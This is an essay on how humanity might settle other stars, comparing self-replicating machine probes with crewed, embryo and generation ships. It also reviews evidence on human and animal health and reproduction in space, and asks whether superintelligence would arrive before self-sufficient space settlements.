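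Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, used this method to ask whether humanity could settle every galaxy within reach. They acknowledged that showing a machine is compatible with known physics is much easier than showing that anyone could ever build it, so they made two assumptions. The first is that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does. Cells copy themselves and brains think, so self-replicating machines and AI should both be possible. The second is that people can automate any task they can perform. If so, the size of a project is no great obstacle, because machines that build machines can take on a job as big as dismantling a planet. It also follows that no starship needs a crew. Because the plan assumes this from the start, it helps show what machines could do alone but is a poor test of whether people would be useful on a voyage.

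### Settling the universe with 30-gram machines

Armstrong and Sandberg distinguished the replicator, which builds copies of itself on arrival, from the probe, which is the replicator plus its rocket and other equipment. To estimate how heavy a replicator must be, they looked at existing designs and at nature. The heaviest design was Robert Freitas's detailed 1980 plan for a self-reproducing interstellar probe, which would run on fusion and need only basic AI. Its replicator would weigh 500 tons and take 500 years to copy itself, largely because it would gather fuel so slowly. The lightest was a proposed molecular assembler with about a hundredth of the mass of a bacterium, but nobody knows how to build one. Living things fall in between. An acorn can weigh as little as a gram, and it grows into an oak tree that makes more acorns.

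They settled on a replicator weighing 30 grams, including the AI and the manipulator arms. This is a guess, since an acorn has soil, water and air, while a replicator would have to build its copy from an asteroid. But they repeated the main calculation with Freitas's figure of 500 tons, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the 30-gram estimate.

They also remarked that a ship full of people could serve as a self-replicating probe. Several couples with life support, a large database and a factory could produce more ships and more crew. But the ship would weigh thousands of tons, accelerate poorly and have "a whole host of social problems", and they did not pursue the idea.

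The energy would come from the Sun. In this scheme, one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury powers a mine, which throws material into orbit to be made into more solar collectors. These beam energy back to the mine. Each round takes five years, but growth is exponential, and the machines use up the whole planet in 31 years. Fixed launchers, such as long rows of electromagnets, would then fire the probes straight at their target galaxies. Because the launchers stay behind, a probe has to carry fuel only for braking.

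Armstrong and Sandberg considered three kinds of braking rocket, and a probe with no rocket that relies on the expansion of the universe to slow down. The last two columns of the table show how long the launches would need the Sun's whole output.

| Braking | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass with a 30 g replicator | Galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30 g replicators | Launch time, 500-ton replicators |
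|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The six hours in their title is therefore the slowest of the four cases for the small replicator. The figure is based on collectors that capture a third of the Sun's output and launchers that waste half of that energy. It covers only the launches, and the journeys would take millions or billions of years. Even so, a civilisation that had spread over a few star systems could start this expansion with a tiny fraction of its energy.

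The risk of hitting dust is one of the weakest points in the plan. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit with the energy of a grenade, so Armstrong and Sandberg allowed 40 probes for each galaxy at that speed. If large grains were ten times as common as they assumed, it would be hard to get beyond our local group of galaxies.

### Why fast crews cost so much

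A rocket has to carry its fuel, and it also has to push the fuel that it hasn't burned yet. The relativistic rocket equation describes the result:

Δv = c × tanh[(u/c) × ln(m<sub>0</sub>/m<sub>1</sub>)]

Here Δv is the change in speed, c is the speed of light, u is the effective speed of the exhaust, m<sub>0</sub> is the mass before braking and m<sub>1</sub> is the mass that remains afterwards. We can rearrange it to find the mass ratio:

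m<sub>0</sub>/m<sub>1</sub> = exp[artanh(Δv/c) ÷ (u/c)]

The fission rocket in Armstrong and Sandberg expels its exhaust at 3.97 per cent of light speed. Stopping from half light speed takes a mass ratio of e^(artanh(0.5)/0.0397), or about e^13.8, which is roughly a million. A 30-gram replicator must therefore begin braking with a total mass of about 31 tonnes, and a crewed ship with a 1,000-tonne payload would need about a billion tonnes.

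The ratio falls quickly at lower speeds. This table applies the same formula to a trip to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, 4.2 light years away. The fusion column uses their value of 0.0843 for u/c.

| Cruising speed (share of light speed) | Years to Proxima Centauri | Mass ratio, fission | Mass ratio, fusion | Mass before braking, 1,000-tonne payload, fission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3,500 tonnes |
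| 10% | 42 | 12.5 | 3.3 | 12,500 tonnes |
| 20% | 21 | 165 | 11 | 165,000 tonnes |
| 50% | 8.4 | 1 million | 675 | 1 billion tonnes |

Travelling for 84 years instead of 8 would cut the mass a crew needs almost 300,000-fold. Without a fixed launcher, the ship would have to accelerate itself as well as brake, which would square the mass ratio, but at 5 per cent of light speed the squared ratio is only about 12.

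These figures depend heavily on the rocket's efficiency, the other weak point that Armstrong and Sandberg identified. They assumed a fission rocket could use 90 per cent of the energy theoretically available from its uranium, while current reactor designs could manage a little over half. At 50 per cent, the mass ratio for braking from half the speed of light rises from a million to more than 100 million, and the 30-gram replicator needs about 3,400 tonnes of fuel.

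The mass ratio is the same for people and machines, so the difference in energy comes from the mass of the payload. At a given speed, launching 1,000 tonnes takes as much energy as launching 33 million of the 30-gram replicators. A civilisation with collectors all around the Sun could accelerate the billion-tonne ship to half the speed of light with the energy they gather in about four minutes, so energy would not stop it from sending people to nearby stars. But it would have to want to send them, because the same energy could send machines to millions of places.

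Other galaxies are much harder for a living crew to reach. Andromeda, the nearest large one, is about 2.5 million light years away. At half light speed, the trip would take five million years, more than ten times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

### Crews that live and die on board

A thousand tonnes is also rather small for a crewed ship. Hein (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, estimated that carrying people between the stars takes about 100 tonnes per person, mostly for the habitat and life support, so 1,000 tonnes would carry ten people. A larger crew would probably have to travel slowly in a generation ship, where the first passengers die on the way and their descendants arrive.

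Researchers disagree about how many people would need to set out. In 2003 the anthropologist John Moore proposed a crew of about 150, based on the marriage patterns of hunter-gatherer bands. He expected the travellers to return to Earth and find partners there, so he was not concerned with whether they could found a new population. In 2014 another anthropologist, Cameron Smith, recommended setting out with 14,000 to 44,000 people, so that about 10,000 healthy people would arrive even after a catastrophe on the way. He allowed for a catastrophe because a ship has no neighbouring villages whose people could replace the dead.

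In *HERITAGE*, Marin (2017) tested both proposals with a computer simulation that follows each crew member through birth, mating and death. After a simulated 200-year flight, Moore's crew had shrunk to about a third of its original size, and about 20 per cent of those left showed some inbreeding. Smith's much larger crew arrived in good genetic health.

Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space journey*, extended the voyage to 6,300 years, the time needed to reach Proxima Centauri at 200 kilometres a second, the planned top speed of NASA's Parker Solar Probe. When they limited women to about two children each, every crew died out, including one of 14,000, which lasted about 1,300 years. They then allowed women three children on average while the ship was below 90 per cent of its capacity of 500, and allowed nobody to conceive while it was above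 that level. People had children only between the ages of 32 and 40, and never with a relative. A disaster struck 30 per cent of the crew in year 2,500. Under these conditions, an initial crew of 50 succeeded about half the time, and a crew of 98 succeeded in all 100 simulated voyages.

The figure of 98 is probably too low. A hundred successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. The disaster came late, when the population had already grown to fill the ship, and the model leaves out mutation, natural selection and genetic drift, which is why Marin and Beluffi call their result a lower limit. The model also assumes that more than 150 generations will obey the breeding rules.

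Smith and Marin later worked together on *World ships* (Hein et al., 2020), a review of the largest kind of generation ship. *World ships* suggests dividing a ship into villages of about 1,000 people each, partly because early farming villages of that size supported themselves for centuries, and partly so that a disease or accident in one village need not kill everyone. One version has a crew of about 4,000. The team could not say how many people it would take to pass on all the knowledge needed to run the ship and build a settlement at the end. That may well be more people than are needed for genetic diversity.

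The mass of these ships depends mostly on how much room people get. One design in the Hein and colleagues review houses 100,000 people at suburban density in a ship of 10 million tonnes without fuel, or 100 tonnes per person. Another gives 250,000 people something more like open countryside and weighs 200 billion tonnes, or 800,000 tonnes per person. The crew would also need farms, because Marin's team calculated in *Numerical constraints on the size of generation ships from total energy expenditure* (2019) that stored food for an interstellar mission could weigh millions of tonnes. They found that 500 people could instead live off less than half a square kilometre of farmland, partly by growing plants in mist without soil.

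Project Hyperion, a design competition for generation ships, announced its winners in 2025. The competition focused on habitat and society rather than propulsion (Davies, 2025, *Project Hyperion Competition Results*). The winning entry, Chrysalis, is a cylinder 58 kilometres long with five concentric layers for farms, parks, homes, industry and storage. Its designers planned for about 1,500 people to travel for around 400 years at 1 per cent of light speed, using fusion engines that don't exist yet. According to Live Science's *Proposed spacecraft could carry up to 2,400 people on a one-way trip*, the first generations would live in isolation in Antarctica for 70 to 80 years before launch. They would give up life in the wider world so that their descendants could board.

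The Chrysalis ship also needs a closed ecosystem that works for centuries. Centauri Dreams' *Chrysalis* (2025), an article on a blog about interstellar travel, describes this as a problem as big as propulsion. Soviet researchers kept a system fully closed for up to 180 days, and a Chinese project supported a crew for about a year, though perhaps without complete recycling. The American Biosphere 2 had serious problems with carbon dioxide and food.

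Even if everything on board worked, the crew might not be the first to arrive. A probe travelling at half light speed could leave 400 years after Chrysalis and still reach Proxima Centauri first.

### Embryos and uploads as cargo

Sending frozen embryos instead of a crew would take much less mass. Crowl, Hunt and Hein (2012), in *Embryo Space Colonisation to Overcome the Interstellar Time Distance Bottleneck*, argued that this would ease many of the problems of speed and vehicle mass. Edwards (2021), in *Android Noahs and embryo Arks*, reviewed the technology for such a mission, in which artificial wombs would bring the embryos to term at the destination. Gale and Wandel replied that this was science fiction, and Edwards answered that he had relied only on current medical research. Both sides have a point, because doctors routinely freeze embryos, but growing one to birth outside a body was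 still far beyond medicine when Edwards wrote.

Machines would also have to raise the first children on an embryo ship, since no adult makes the trip. For that reason, Hein and colleagues ranked embryo ships last for passing on knowledge among five ways of moving people between stars. But they ranked embryo ships first for technological maturity, ahead of generation ships, and that ranking seems too high. They placed generation ships last or joint last for mass, trip time, energy and development cost. Hibernating crews would need less room than waking ones, but at the time of the review, the longest suspended animation on record was under an hour.

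Uploads are easier to store than embryos. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that the connections in a human brain would take up about 100 terabytes. At the highest storage density they thought reasonable, one gram of diamond could hold uploads of the whole population of Britain. Running an upload would take far more mass. Hein extrapolated computing trends to 2050 and estimated that a machine matching one human brain would weigh 260 tonnes, including 40 tonnes of computers, 100 tonnes of solar cells and 100 tonnes of radiators. That is more than twice his figure for a living passenger, though he expected machines to become lighter than people later this century. A probe could avoid most of this mass by carrying the uploads switched off and building the computers on arrival.

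Of the two kinds of cargo, only the embryos would become biological humans.

### Machines first, people afterwards

The light-payload argument applies only to the journey, so it does not imply that only machines will settle other stars. Once a self-replicating probe arrives, it could use the materials of a whole planetary system to build homes for people as easily as computers. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, describe a "Founder" probe that would use local materials to build a habitat ready for humans, perhaps as part of an embryo mission, and might even terraform a planet. People could then follow in a slow ship, or the machines could raise them there from embryos.

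Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people can eventually do anything that nature does. If so, a replicator could even assemble a human cell from a stored genome. The genome's data, about six billion bits, would add almost nothing to the mass of a 30-gram probe. Biological humans could then live in galaxies too far away for any living person to travel to.

We can therefore infer very little from the small probe about how much of the civilisation would be human, because its builders could program it to fill every system with people, computers or nothing. Their instructions might also last. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that if probes fly directly to their targets, there could be as few as two steps between the original civilisation and its most distant colonies, so values would have little chance to drift. Whoever controls the first launches might therefore decide what happens almost everywhere.

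The machines would have to carry out their instructions after a very long time with nobody to check on them. People on Earth could not practically intervene, since even a message takes more than four years to reach Proxima Centauri.

### Staying near the Sun

Inside the Solar System, the mass penalty for carrying people nearly disappears. A ship moving at 100 kilometres a second could reach Jupiter in about three months, and the fission rocket in the example above could brake from that speed using fuel equal to less than 1 per cent of the ship's mass. Chemical rockets are far less efficient, but they have already taken people to the Moon. Settlers in the Solar System can also receive supplies, call for help, sometimes go back, and build the heaviest parts of their homes from local rock.

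People need not live on planets. In the 1970s the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed building large rotating space habitats with soil, houses and farmland on the inside. Rotation presses people against the outer wall with an acceleration of ω²r, where ω is the rotation rate in radians per second and r is the radius. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026) calculates that Earth-like gravity at two turns a minute requires a radius of 224 metres. *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024) gives a radius of 250 metres for Kalpana, a proposed station for 3,000 people, and 830 metres for the Stanford Torus, which would house 10,000. The Stanford Torus would need to turn only about once a minute to produce Earth-like gravity.

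Much bigger habitats may be possible. Hein and colleagues mention the McKendree cylinder, which would be 4,610 kilometres long and house about 12 times the present human population. Going by mass alone, Mercury contains enough material for about four million of these cylinders. Armstrong and Sandberg would turn Mercury into solar collectors, so people and machines might need the same matter.

Habitats like these give biological humans their best chance of living in space in large numbers. But if machines took all the other stars, people using all of the Sun's light would have only about one part in a hundred billion of the galaxy's starlight.

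Present technology is a long way from this. Turyshev found that a settlement of 1,000 people growing by 1 per cent a year would need about 1.8 tonnes of new and replacement equipment per person every year. Making that equipment locally would raise the settlement's average electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts. Radiation shielding on Mars could take about 63,000 tonnes of cover per hectare. In a separate example, a pilot plant producing 100 tonnes a year would reduce deliveries from Earth over ten years from 1,000 tonnes to 419. Turyshev considers settlements that depend on Earth a credible goal, but says nobody can yet put a date on independent ones, partly because we don't know whether people could stay healthy and have children there.

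That matters for survival as well as for travel, because a settlement that needs parts and medicines from Earth would not survive for long after a disaster there.

### Motive, reliability and cost

An interstellar voyage would need a motive as well as the means to make it. According to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), models of galactic settlement generally assume that population pressure drives it. But a civilisation with a stable population would not face this pressure, and sending away a few thousand people at a time would hardly relieve it in a growing one.

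Armstrong and Sandberg suggest other motives. Some groups may want to spread life or value through the universe, others may want to escape, and a ruling group may send probes to stop them. A civilisation might also spread out to survive disasters, or to claim galaxies before somebody else does. They argue that expansion needs only one group with a motive and the means, while staying at home needs everyone's agreement. This is a good reason to expect that something would leave, but a much weaker reason to expect that people would. Machines can guard or claim a galaxy, and they may be able to spread value too. Escape and the wish to live somewhere new most clearly call for people to travel, but people escaping a powerful enemy would be safest at very high speeds, where living crews are hardest to carry.

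Long voyages also need machinery that hardly ever fails. Hein and colleagues report that a world ship would have to replace about three parts a second, or nearly 100 million a year, to reach 99.99 per cent reliability. Even 85 per cent reliability would take one replacement every 20 seconds. They conclude that the crew could not keep up and that the ship would need sophisticated AI to maintain it. The people on board would then depend on machines for their air and food for centuries, even if they remained formally in charge. On an uncrewed probe, the computers must still work after thousands or millions of years in space.

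Hein and colleagues cite estimates that a world ship would cost about $10,000 trillion, roughly 100 times as much as a large fusion-powered probe. If growth continues at around its present rate, they expect the world to be able to afford one between 2300 and 3000, by which time it would probably have a cheaper way to send people. An industrial explosion could bring these dates much closer. Growth that takes 460 years at 2 per cent a year would take about 35 years at 30 per cent. But growth that fast would come from robots and AI, and a civilisation that had them could send machines first.

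## Experiments on human and animal bodies in space

Experiments can test whether settlers would stay healthy and have children, but those done so far have been small. More than 560 people had flown in space by 2019, according to *Systematic biomedical research of the NASA Twins Study* (Dai, Lei and colleagues, 2019). The longest single flight lasted 437 days. Nearly all of these people remained in low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, where the planet's magnetic field deflects much of the radiation from space. The crews that went to the Moon were away for less than two weeks.

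### Adults after months in orbit

The NASA Twins Study, the best-known study of a long spaceflight, had one subject in space. Scott Kelly spent nearly a year on the International Space Station (ISS) while his identical twin Mark, a former astronaut, stayed on Earth for comparison, according to *Telomeres and aging*. *Translating current biomedical therapies for long duration, deep space missions* reports that researchers took 18 kinds of sample and followed both men from five months before the flight to eight months after it.

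Scott's retinas thickened and his arteries changed size in space, but both were normal again six months after he landed. His telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes that usually shorten with age, grew longer in orbit but shrank after he returned, leaving him with more short ones than before the flight. *Circadian regulation in aging* also reports that he had more DNA damage and altered cognitive function six months after landing.

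A study of one pair of twins cannot separate the effects of spaceflight from everything else that happened to Scott that year. Researchers have studied larger groups on shorter missions. *Time-resolved molecular measurements reveal changes in astronauts during spaceflight* followed 27 astronauts who spent an average of 165 days on the ISS. *Multi-omic, Single-Cell, and Biochemical Profiles of Astronauts Guide Pharmacological Strategies* compared Scott's blood with that of 28 people on six-month missions. It describes a spike of inflammation when he landed, then signs of muscle regeneration.

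Spaceflight most consistently damages bone and muscle. NASA estimates that weight-bearing bones lose about 1 to 1.5 per cent of their mineral density a month without countermeasures, and crews exercise for about two hours a day to slow the loss. Many astronauts also develop swelling at the back of the eye. Fluid moving towards the head is a likely cause, but nobody has done a lumbar puncture in orbit to measure the pressure around the brain. Researchers on Earth imitate the condition by keeping volunteers in bed with their heads tilted down. A commentary included in a July reading list from NASA (2026) calls this a "problematic" substitute.

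Settlers would weigh about a sixth of their Earth weight on the Moon and a bit more than a third on Mars. Nobody has spent much more than three days in lunar gravity, and nobody has been to Mars. The best evidence comes from 24 mice that spent about 35 days on the ISS. Six were weightless, and the others lived in a centrifuge in groups of six, at a third, two thirds and all of Earth's gravity. The paper's title summarises the result: *0.33g mitigates muscle atrophy while 0.67g preserves muscle function*. Martian gravity is close to 0.33g, so people there might slowly lose some muscle. Lunar gravity is only half the lowest level in the centrifuge. Nobody has measured what either does to a human body over decades.

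### Radiation on the way to Mars and after landing

Radiation doses are easier to measure, because detectors can be sent where people haven't been. Doses are given in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that weights radiation by the biological harm it does. People on Earth get two or three mSv a year from natural sources. *Germline transmission of cryopreserved mouse spermatogonial stem cells* (Kanatsu-Shinohara, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) reports the dose recorded on the ISS over 181 days. The Mars figures come from an instrument on NASA's Curiosity rover, which took readings during the flight to Mars and after landing.

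| Place | Dose per day | Days to reach NASA's career limit of 600 mSv |
|---|---|---|
| ISS | 0.59 mSv | about 1,020 |
| Flight to Mars | 1.84 mSv | about 330 |
| Surface of Mars | 0.64 mSv | about 940 |

A mission with 180 days of travel each way and 500 days on Mars would expose each astronaut to about 980 mSv of radiation. That is well over NASA's limit, but by the usual rule of thumb it would raise a person's risk of dying of cancer by only about five percentage points, which many volunteers would accept.

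Settlers would face more radiation because they stay. Sixty years on the open surface of Mars would expose them to about 14,000 mSv. They could avoid most of this by living under soil. The cover in Turyshev's estimate weighs 6.3 tonnes per square metre, compared with about 10 for the Earth's atmosphere. So adults could probably avoid an extreme dose on Mars if they were willing to spend most of their lives indoors.

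Radiation is a harder problem during pregnancy. American rules for radiation workers allow a fetus 5 mSv over the whole pregnancy, and a fetus on the open surface of Mars would receive that dose in eight days. Staying within the limit for nine months would require shielding that cut the dose about 35-fold.

### Sperm, embryos and pregnancies

A settlement whose inhabitants cannot reproduce will last only as long as it receives immigrants. No mammal is known to have completed a life cycle off Earth, from conception through birth to having young of its own. Bolakhe (2026), in *Can Humans Get Pregnant in Space?*, reports that decades of experiments have covered only parts of the cycle.

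Stored sperm can survive years in orbit. A Japanese team freeze-dried sperm from 12 mice, kept it on the ISS and later used it to fertilise fresh eggs on Earth. Sperm that had spent nearly three years in orbit produced about 240 healthy pups, and sperm that had spent nearly six years there produced about 170 more. The pups that mated had healthy children and grandchildren. But Temming notes in *Mouse sperm thrived despite six years of exposure to space radiation* that radiation damages DNA partly by breaking up water molecules, and dried sperm contains no water. Kanatsu-Shinohara and colleagues also got offspring from frozen sperm-producing stem cells. These results are encouraging for sending stored sperm to another planet, but they provide little evidence about the fertility of a man who lives there.

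Male mice kept on the International Space Station for 35 days sired healthy offspring (Matsumura, Noda and colleagues, 2019). An earlier 91-day flight severely damaged mouse testes. More than half the animals died in some of these experiments, so general stress might have caused the damage.

Sperm also have to find the egg. Bolakhe describes an Australian experiment in which human, mouse and pig sperm swam through a small maze inside a clinostat, a machine that keeps turning cells so that no direction is consistently down. The number reaching the end fell by 30 to 50 per cent, though adding the hormone progesterone helped. I would not put much weight on the exact figure, because clinostats may exaggerate the effects of weightlessness. Many clinostat studies had suggested mammalian embryos could not develop without gravity, yet mouse embryos did develop in orbit (Ruden and Rappolee, 2024,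 *Effects of gravity, microgravity or microgravity simulation on early mouse embryogenesis*).

There have been two such embryo experiments. In the first, a Chinese satellite carried 3,400 two-cell embryos and cultured them for 64 hours. Only a few became healthy blastocysts, the hollow balls of cells that implant in the womb, and their DNA showed changes like those that low doses of radiation cause on Earth.

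The second experiment had better controls. In *Effect of microgravity on mammalian embryo development* (2023), Wakayama, Kikuchi and colleagues prepared three groups of 360 frozen embryos, and astronauts on the ISS thawed two of the groups and cultured them for four days. Of the embryos the team recovered, 17 of 72 had become blastocysts in weightlessness, 19 of 61 in a centrifuge that simulated Earth gravity on the ISS, and 82 of 134 on the ground. The two groups in orbit did about equally badly, so weightlessness explains little of the shortfall. Radiation, vibration at launch or inexperienced handling might explain the rest, though the team found no extra DNA damage.

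Weightlessness may still have had one effect. In 3 of the 12 weightless blastocysts examined for it, some cells that should have been in a single cluster were outside it, compared with about 7 per cent of blastocysts on the ground. If the cluster splits in two, the result is identical twins who share a placenta, which makes the pregnancy riskier. Twelve blastocysts are too few to rule out chance. The paper's highlights include the claim "Mammals can thrive in space", but four days in a culture device with no womb is weak evidence for that.

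According to *Reproduction and the Early Development of Vertebrates in Space*, only three spaceflights have carried pregnant rats, all well into pregnancy before launch. In 1983 the Soviet satellite Cosmos-1514 carried ten from about day 13 to day 18 of a three-week pregnancy. Researchers dissected five and let the other five give birth on Earth. Four had live litters. The fifth, weakened by the flight, spent two days in labour with one very large pup stuck in the birth canal, and the whole litter died. More of the live pups died in their first week than usual, but the survivors grew up and bred. Four live litters from five rats is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent.

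The only recorded attempt to get rats to mate in orbit was in 1979, with five females and two males. Two females showed signs of early pregnancy, but none gave birth. None of the rats in the control group on the ground gave birth either, so the experiment doesn't show whether spaceflight was the cause.

More recent studies have looked at mothers after they returned to Earth. In 2025 four mice spent 14 days in orbit on a Chinese mission, and one later had nine pups, six of which survived, as VICE's *A Mouse Just Had Babies After Going to Space* reported. She gave birth 26 days after landing, and mouse pregnancies last about three weeks, so she probably conceived on Earth.

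In a more worrying NASA experiment, female mice spent 42 days on the ISS and came back about as fertile as mice that had stayed on Earth. But their children and grandchildren had fewer and smaller litters and lower levels of important reproductive hormones, according to Live Science's *Spaceflight may harm the reproductive system of astronauts' kids and grandkids*. This is only one study, and it conflicts with the finding that the stored sperm produced healthy descendants, though a living mother goes through stresses that dried sperm doesn't. If the result holds up, examining returned astronauts would not be enough to show that long flights are safe for their children and grandchildren.

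### What is known about human fertility

Data on humans are much scarcer. NASA doesn't allow pregnant people to fly in space, and several astronauts have had healthy babies after returning. One widely repeated warning, that a trip to Mars could make a woman lose up to half of her remaining eggs, appears in *Long-term space missions' effects on the human organism* and comes from an expert opinion. The literature search in *The effect of space travel on human reproductive health* found no original data on astronauts' reproductive capacity or their age at menopause. A review by Marin, Bordin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Earth, Beyond Time*, also describes the human data as scarce.

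In July 2026 a Chinese team reported turning human embryonic stem cells into early reproductive cells in orbit for the first time. The success rate was about half that on Earth, and early sperm-producing cells multiplied over 25 per cent more slowly, according to Shi (2026) in *Chinese scientists have bad news on having babies in space*. But in *A systematic review of microgravity on reproductive systems*, Lung, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe other cell studies in which simulated weightlessness sped up the development of male mouse germ cells, and they warn against general conclusions.

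No mammal has been born or grown up in space. Quail chicks hatched on the Soviet station Mir in 1990, but quail raised in weightlessness cannot peck normally. A child who grew up on Mars might have similar trouble on Earth, though perhaps none on Mars.

### Air, water and food in a sealed habitat

Even healthy settlers would need food and air. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) reports that the planetary scientist Robin Wordsworth compares the 3 to 10 hectares that support each person in an industrialised country with the space on the ISS, which has roughly the internal volume of a Boeing 747. The station can support its crew because cargo ships keep supplying it.

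The comparison overstates the problem somewhat, because those hectares include forest to absorb the carbon dioxide from burning fuel, and settlers could use nuclear or solar power instead. The farms planned for generation ships would take up only about a tenth of a hectare per person. But that figure is a calculation, and crews who have tried living in sealed habitats on Earth have had mixed results.

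| Trial | Crew | Longest run | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS-3, Siberia, 1972–73 | 3 | 180 days | Recycled nearly all its air and most of its water, but relied on imported dried meat and stored much of its waste |
| Biosphere 2, Arizona, 1991–93 | 8 | 2 years | Grew most of its food, but the crew lost weight and oxygen fell from 21 to about 14.5 per cent |
| Lunar Palace 1, Beijing, 2017–18 | 4 at a time | 370 days | Recycled about 98 per cent of its material, with two groups taking turns inside |

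The most instructive failure was at Biosphere 2, where microbes in the rich soil used up oxygen faster than the plants could replace it. The carbon dioxide they gave off would normally have been a clue, but the building's concrete absorbed much of it. After 16 months the managers had to pump in oxygen from outside. A crew on the way to another star would have to work out the cause in time and fix it with whatever was on board.

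Spare supplies could make up for incomplete recycling. A person takes in roughly 5 kilograms of oxygen, water and food a day. If a ship lost 2 per cent of that, 1,500 people travelling for 400 years would need about 22,000 tonnes of spare supplies, which is not much for a ship of that kind. Settlers on Mars could replace some of their losses from local ice and air. The bigger worry is whether the system would stay stable for centuries, which a one-year run can't show. All three trials also had Earth's gravity and outside power, and the people inside could leave.

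### Changing the habitat or changing the settlers

Advocates of settlement can fairly reply that most of these harms come from weightlessness and thin walls, and that nobody proposes raising children in those conditions. A large rotating habitat like O'Neill's could provide full gravity, and animal experiments suggest that this would help. Among newt embryos that developed in weightlessness, 81 per cent had a defect in the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord, compared with 28 per cent in a centrifuge in orbit. Most of the weightless newts recovered anyway. Spinning Wakayama's mouse embryos in a centrifuge had no obvious benefit, but the team suspected that the rotation itself had harmed them. Centrifuges on the ISS are tiny and have to spin fast. The one that held the 24 mice had a radius of 15 centimetres and turned 77 times a minute to produce Earth gravity, while a large habitat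 would need only one or two turns a minute.

Shielding also works if there is enough of it. Bolakhe notes that fast particles can get through a thin hull and set off showers of secondary particles inside, and that NASA is looking at better materials, such as water and boron nitride nanotubes. Near the Sun, builders could use rock. Starships would be harder to shield. At 6.3 tonnes per square metre, the 100 tonnes per passenger that Hein allowed would cover only 16 square metres, even if all of it were shielding. Very large ships would be easier to shield because they have less hull per person.

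So the evidence from these experiments counts more against living on the Moon or Mars than against living in large, well-shielded habitats. If a habitat reproduced Earth's gravity, air and radiation levels closely enough, there would be no obvious reason for human biology to fail there.

The other option is to modify the settlers genetically. In 2016 Japanese researchers gave cultured human cells a gene from tardigrades, tiny animals that survive huge doses of radiation, and X-rays then did about 40 per cent less damage to the cells' DNA. A pregnancy on the surface of Mars would need a reduction of about 97 per cent, which a few metres of soil would provide much more simply. Adapting people to low gravity looks harder still, since gravity affects bones, muscles, circulation and balance. Genetic modification might eventually make settlers more comfortable, but edited genes that children inherit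 would need testing over generations, just as low gravity does.

### How much superintelligence could speed this up

Superintelligent researchers could shorten much of this work. They could design better habitats, run thousands of animal experiments at once in robotic laboratories, and treat problems that doctors now only monitor. Mice can breed at about two months old, so a colony in orbit could go through ten generations in about three years.

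Studies in humans take longer, with about twenty years needed to see whether a child conceived on Mars grows up healthy and perhaps fifty to see whether that child's own children are healthy. Greater intelligence would not make children mature faster. A small settlement would also take a long time to have enough births to detect a rise in birth defects. About 3 per cent of babies on Earth have a serious birth defect, and detecting a doubling of that rate with reasonable reliability takes roughly 300 births. A settlement of 1,000 people having 15 babies a year would need 20 years to reach that number.

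A superintelligence might avoid the wait for experimental results by simulating human development well enough to predict them. I think this is possible in principle, but people would want to check the simulation against real children before trusting it, especially if harm can skip the mother and appear in her offspring, as the results from the NASA mice suggest. Copying Earth's conditions so closely that little is left to test is the shortcut that depends least on a perfect simulation.

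People may have children in space before research has shown whether it is safe. Bolakhe quotes the biologist Douglas Ruden, who expects that somebody will eventually get pregnant there, by accident or on purpose. The first children would then be test subjects, and another scientist in the same article points out that a baby cannot consent to this.

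## Whether superintelligence would arrive before space settlement

It would take about fifty years from the first birth on Mars to learn whether the settlers' grandchildren are healthy, and superintelligence could easily arrive before then. If superintelligence comes first, it will probably design the ships, choose the destinations and write the probes' instructions, either for itself or for whoever controls it. If self-sufficient settlements come first, people will already own land and run governments on several worlds, and anyone planning a larger expansion will have to deal with them.

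Early settlers in space may keep their advantage for a very long time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. They argue that Russia is still powerful largely because of that land. They also think star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settles one first could hold it indefinitely.

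Settling other worlds first would protect people less against machines than against disasters on Earth. A self-sufficient town on Mars could survive an asteroid strike on Earth, but a hostile superintelligence could send machines to Mars more easily than people can go there. Settlers would mainly gain a claim to some of the territory and perhaps a say in what happens next.

### From AI research to an industrial explosion

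The case for superintelligence arriving first starts with the rapid growth of research labour. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling tenfold a year while the hardware available to run models was growing 2.5-fold. They describe this as growth at least 600 times faster than that of human effort, a ratio based on comparing 2,400 per cent with 4 per cent. Measured by doublings, the ratio is about 80, since AI effort was doubling every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years.

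Growth this fast makes little difference while AI does a small part of the world's research. But once AI does as much as people do, total research effort grows almost as fast as AI effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely within two decades and could happen within one. In their conservative scenario, AI effort then grows fivefold a year for ten years, or about 10 million-fold in total. In their aggressive scenario, it keeps growing 25-fold a year, or about 100 trillion-fold over the same period.

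The aggressive scenario depends on a software feedback loop, meaning an intelligence explosion that continues without more chips. The loop keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. If one generation of AI researchers makes the next twice as good, but that next generation improves its successor by only 50 per cent, the gains soon dwindle. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even.

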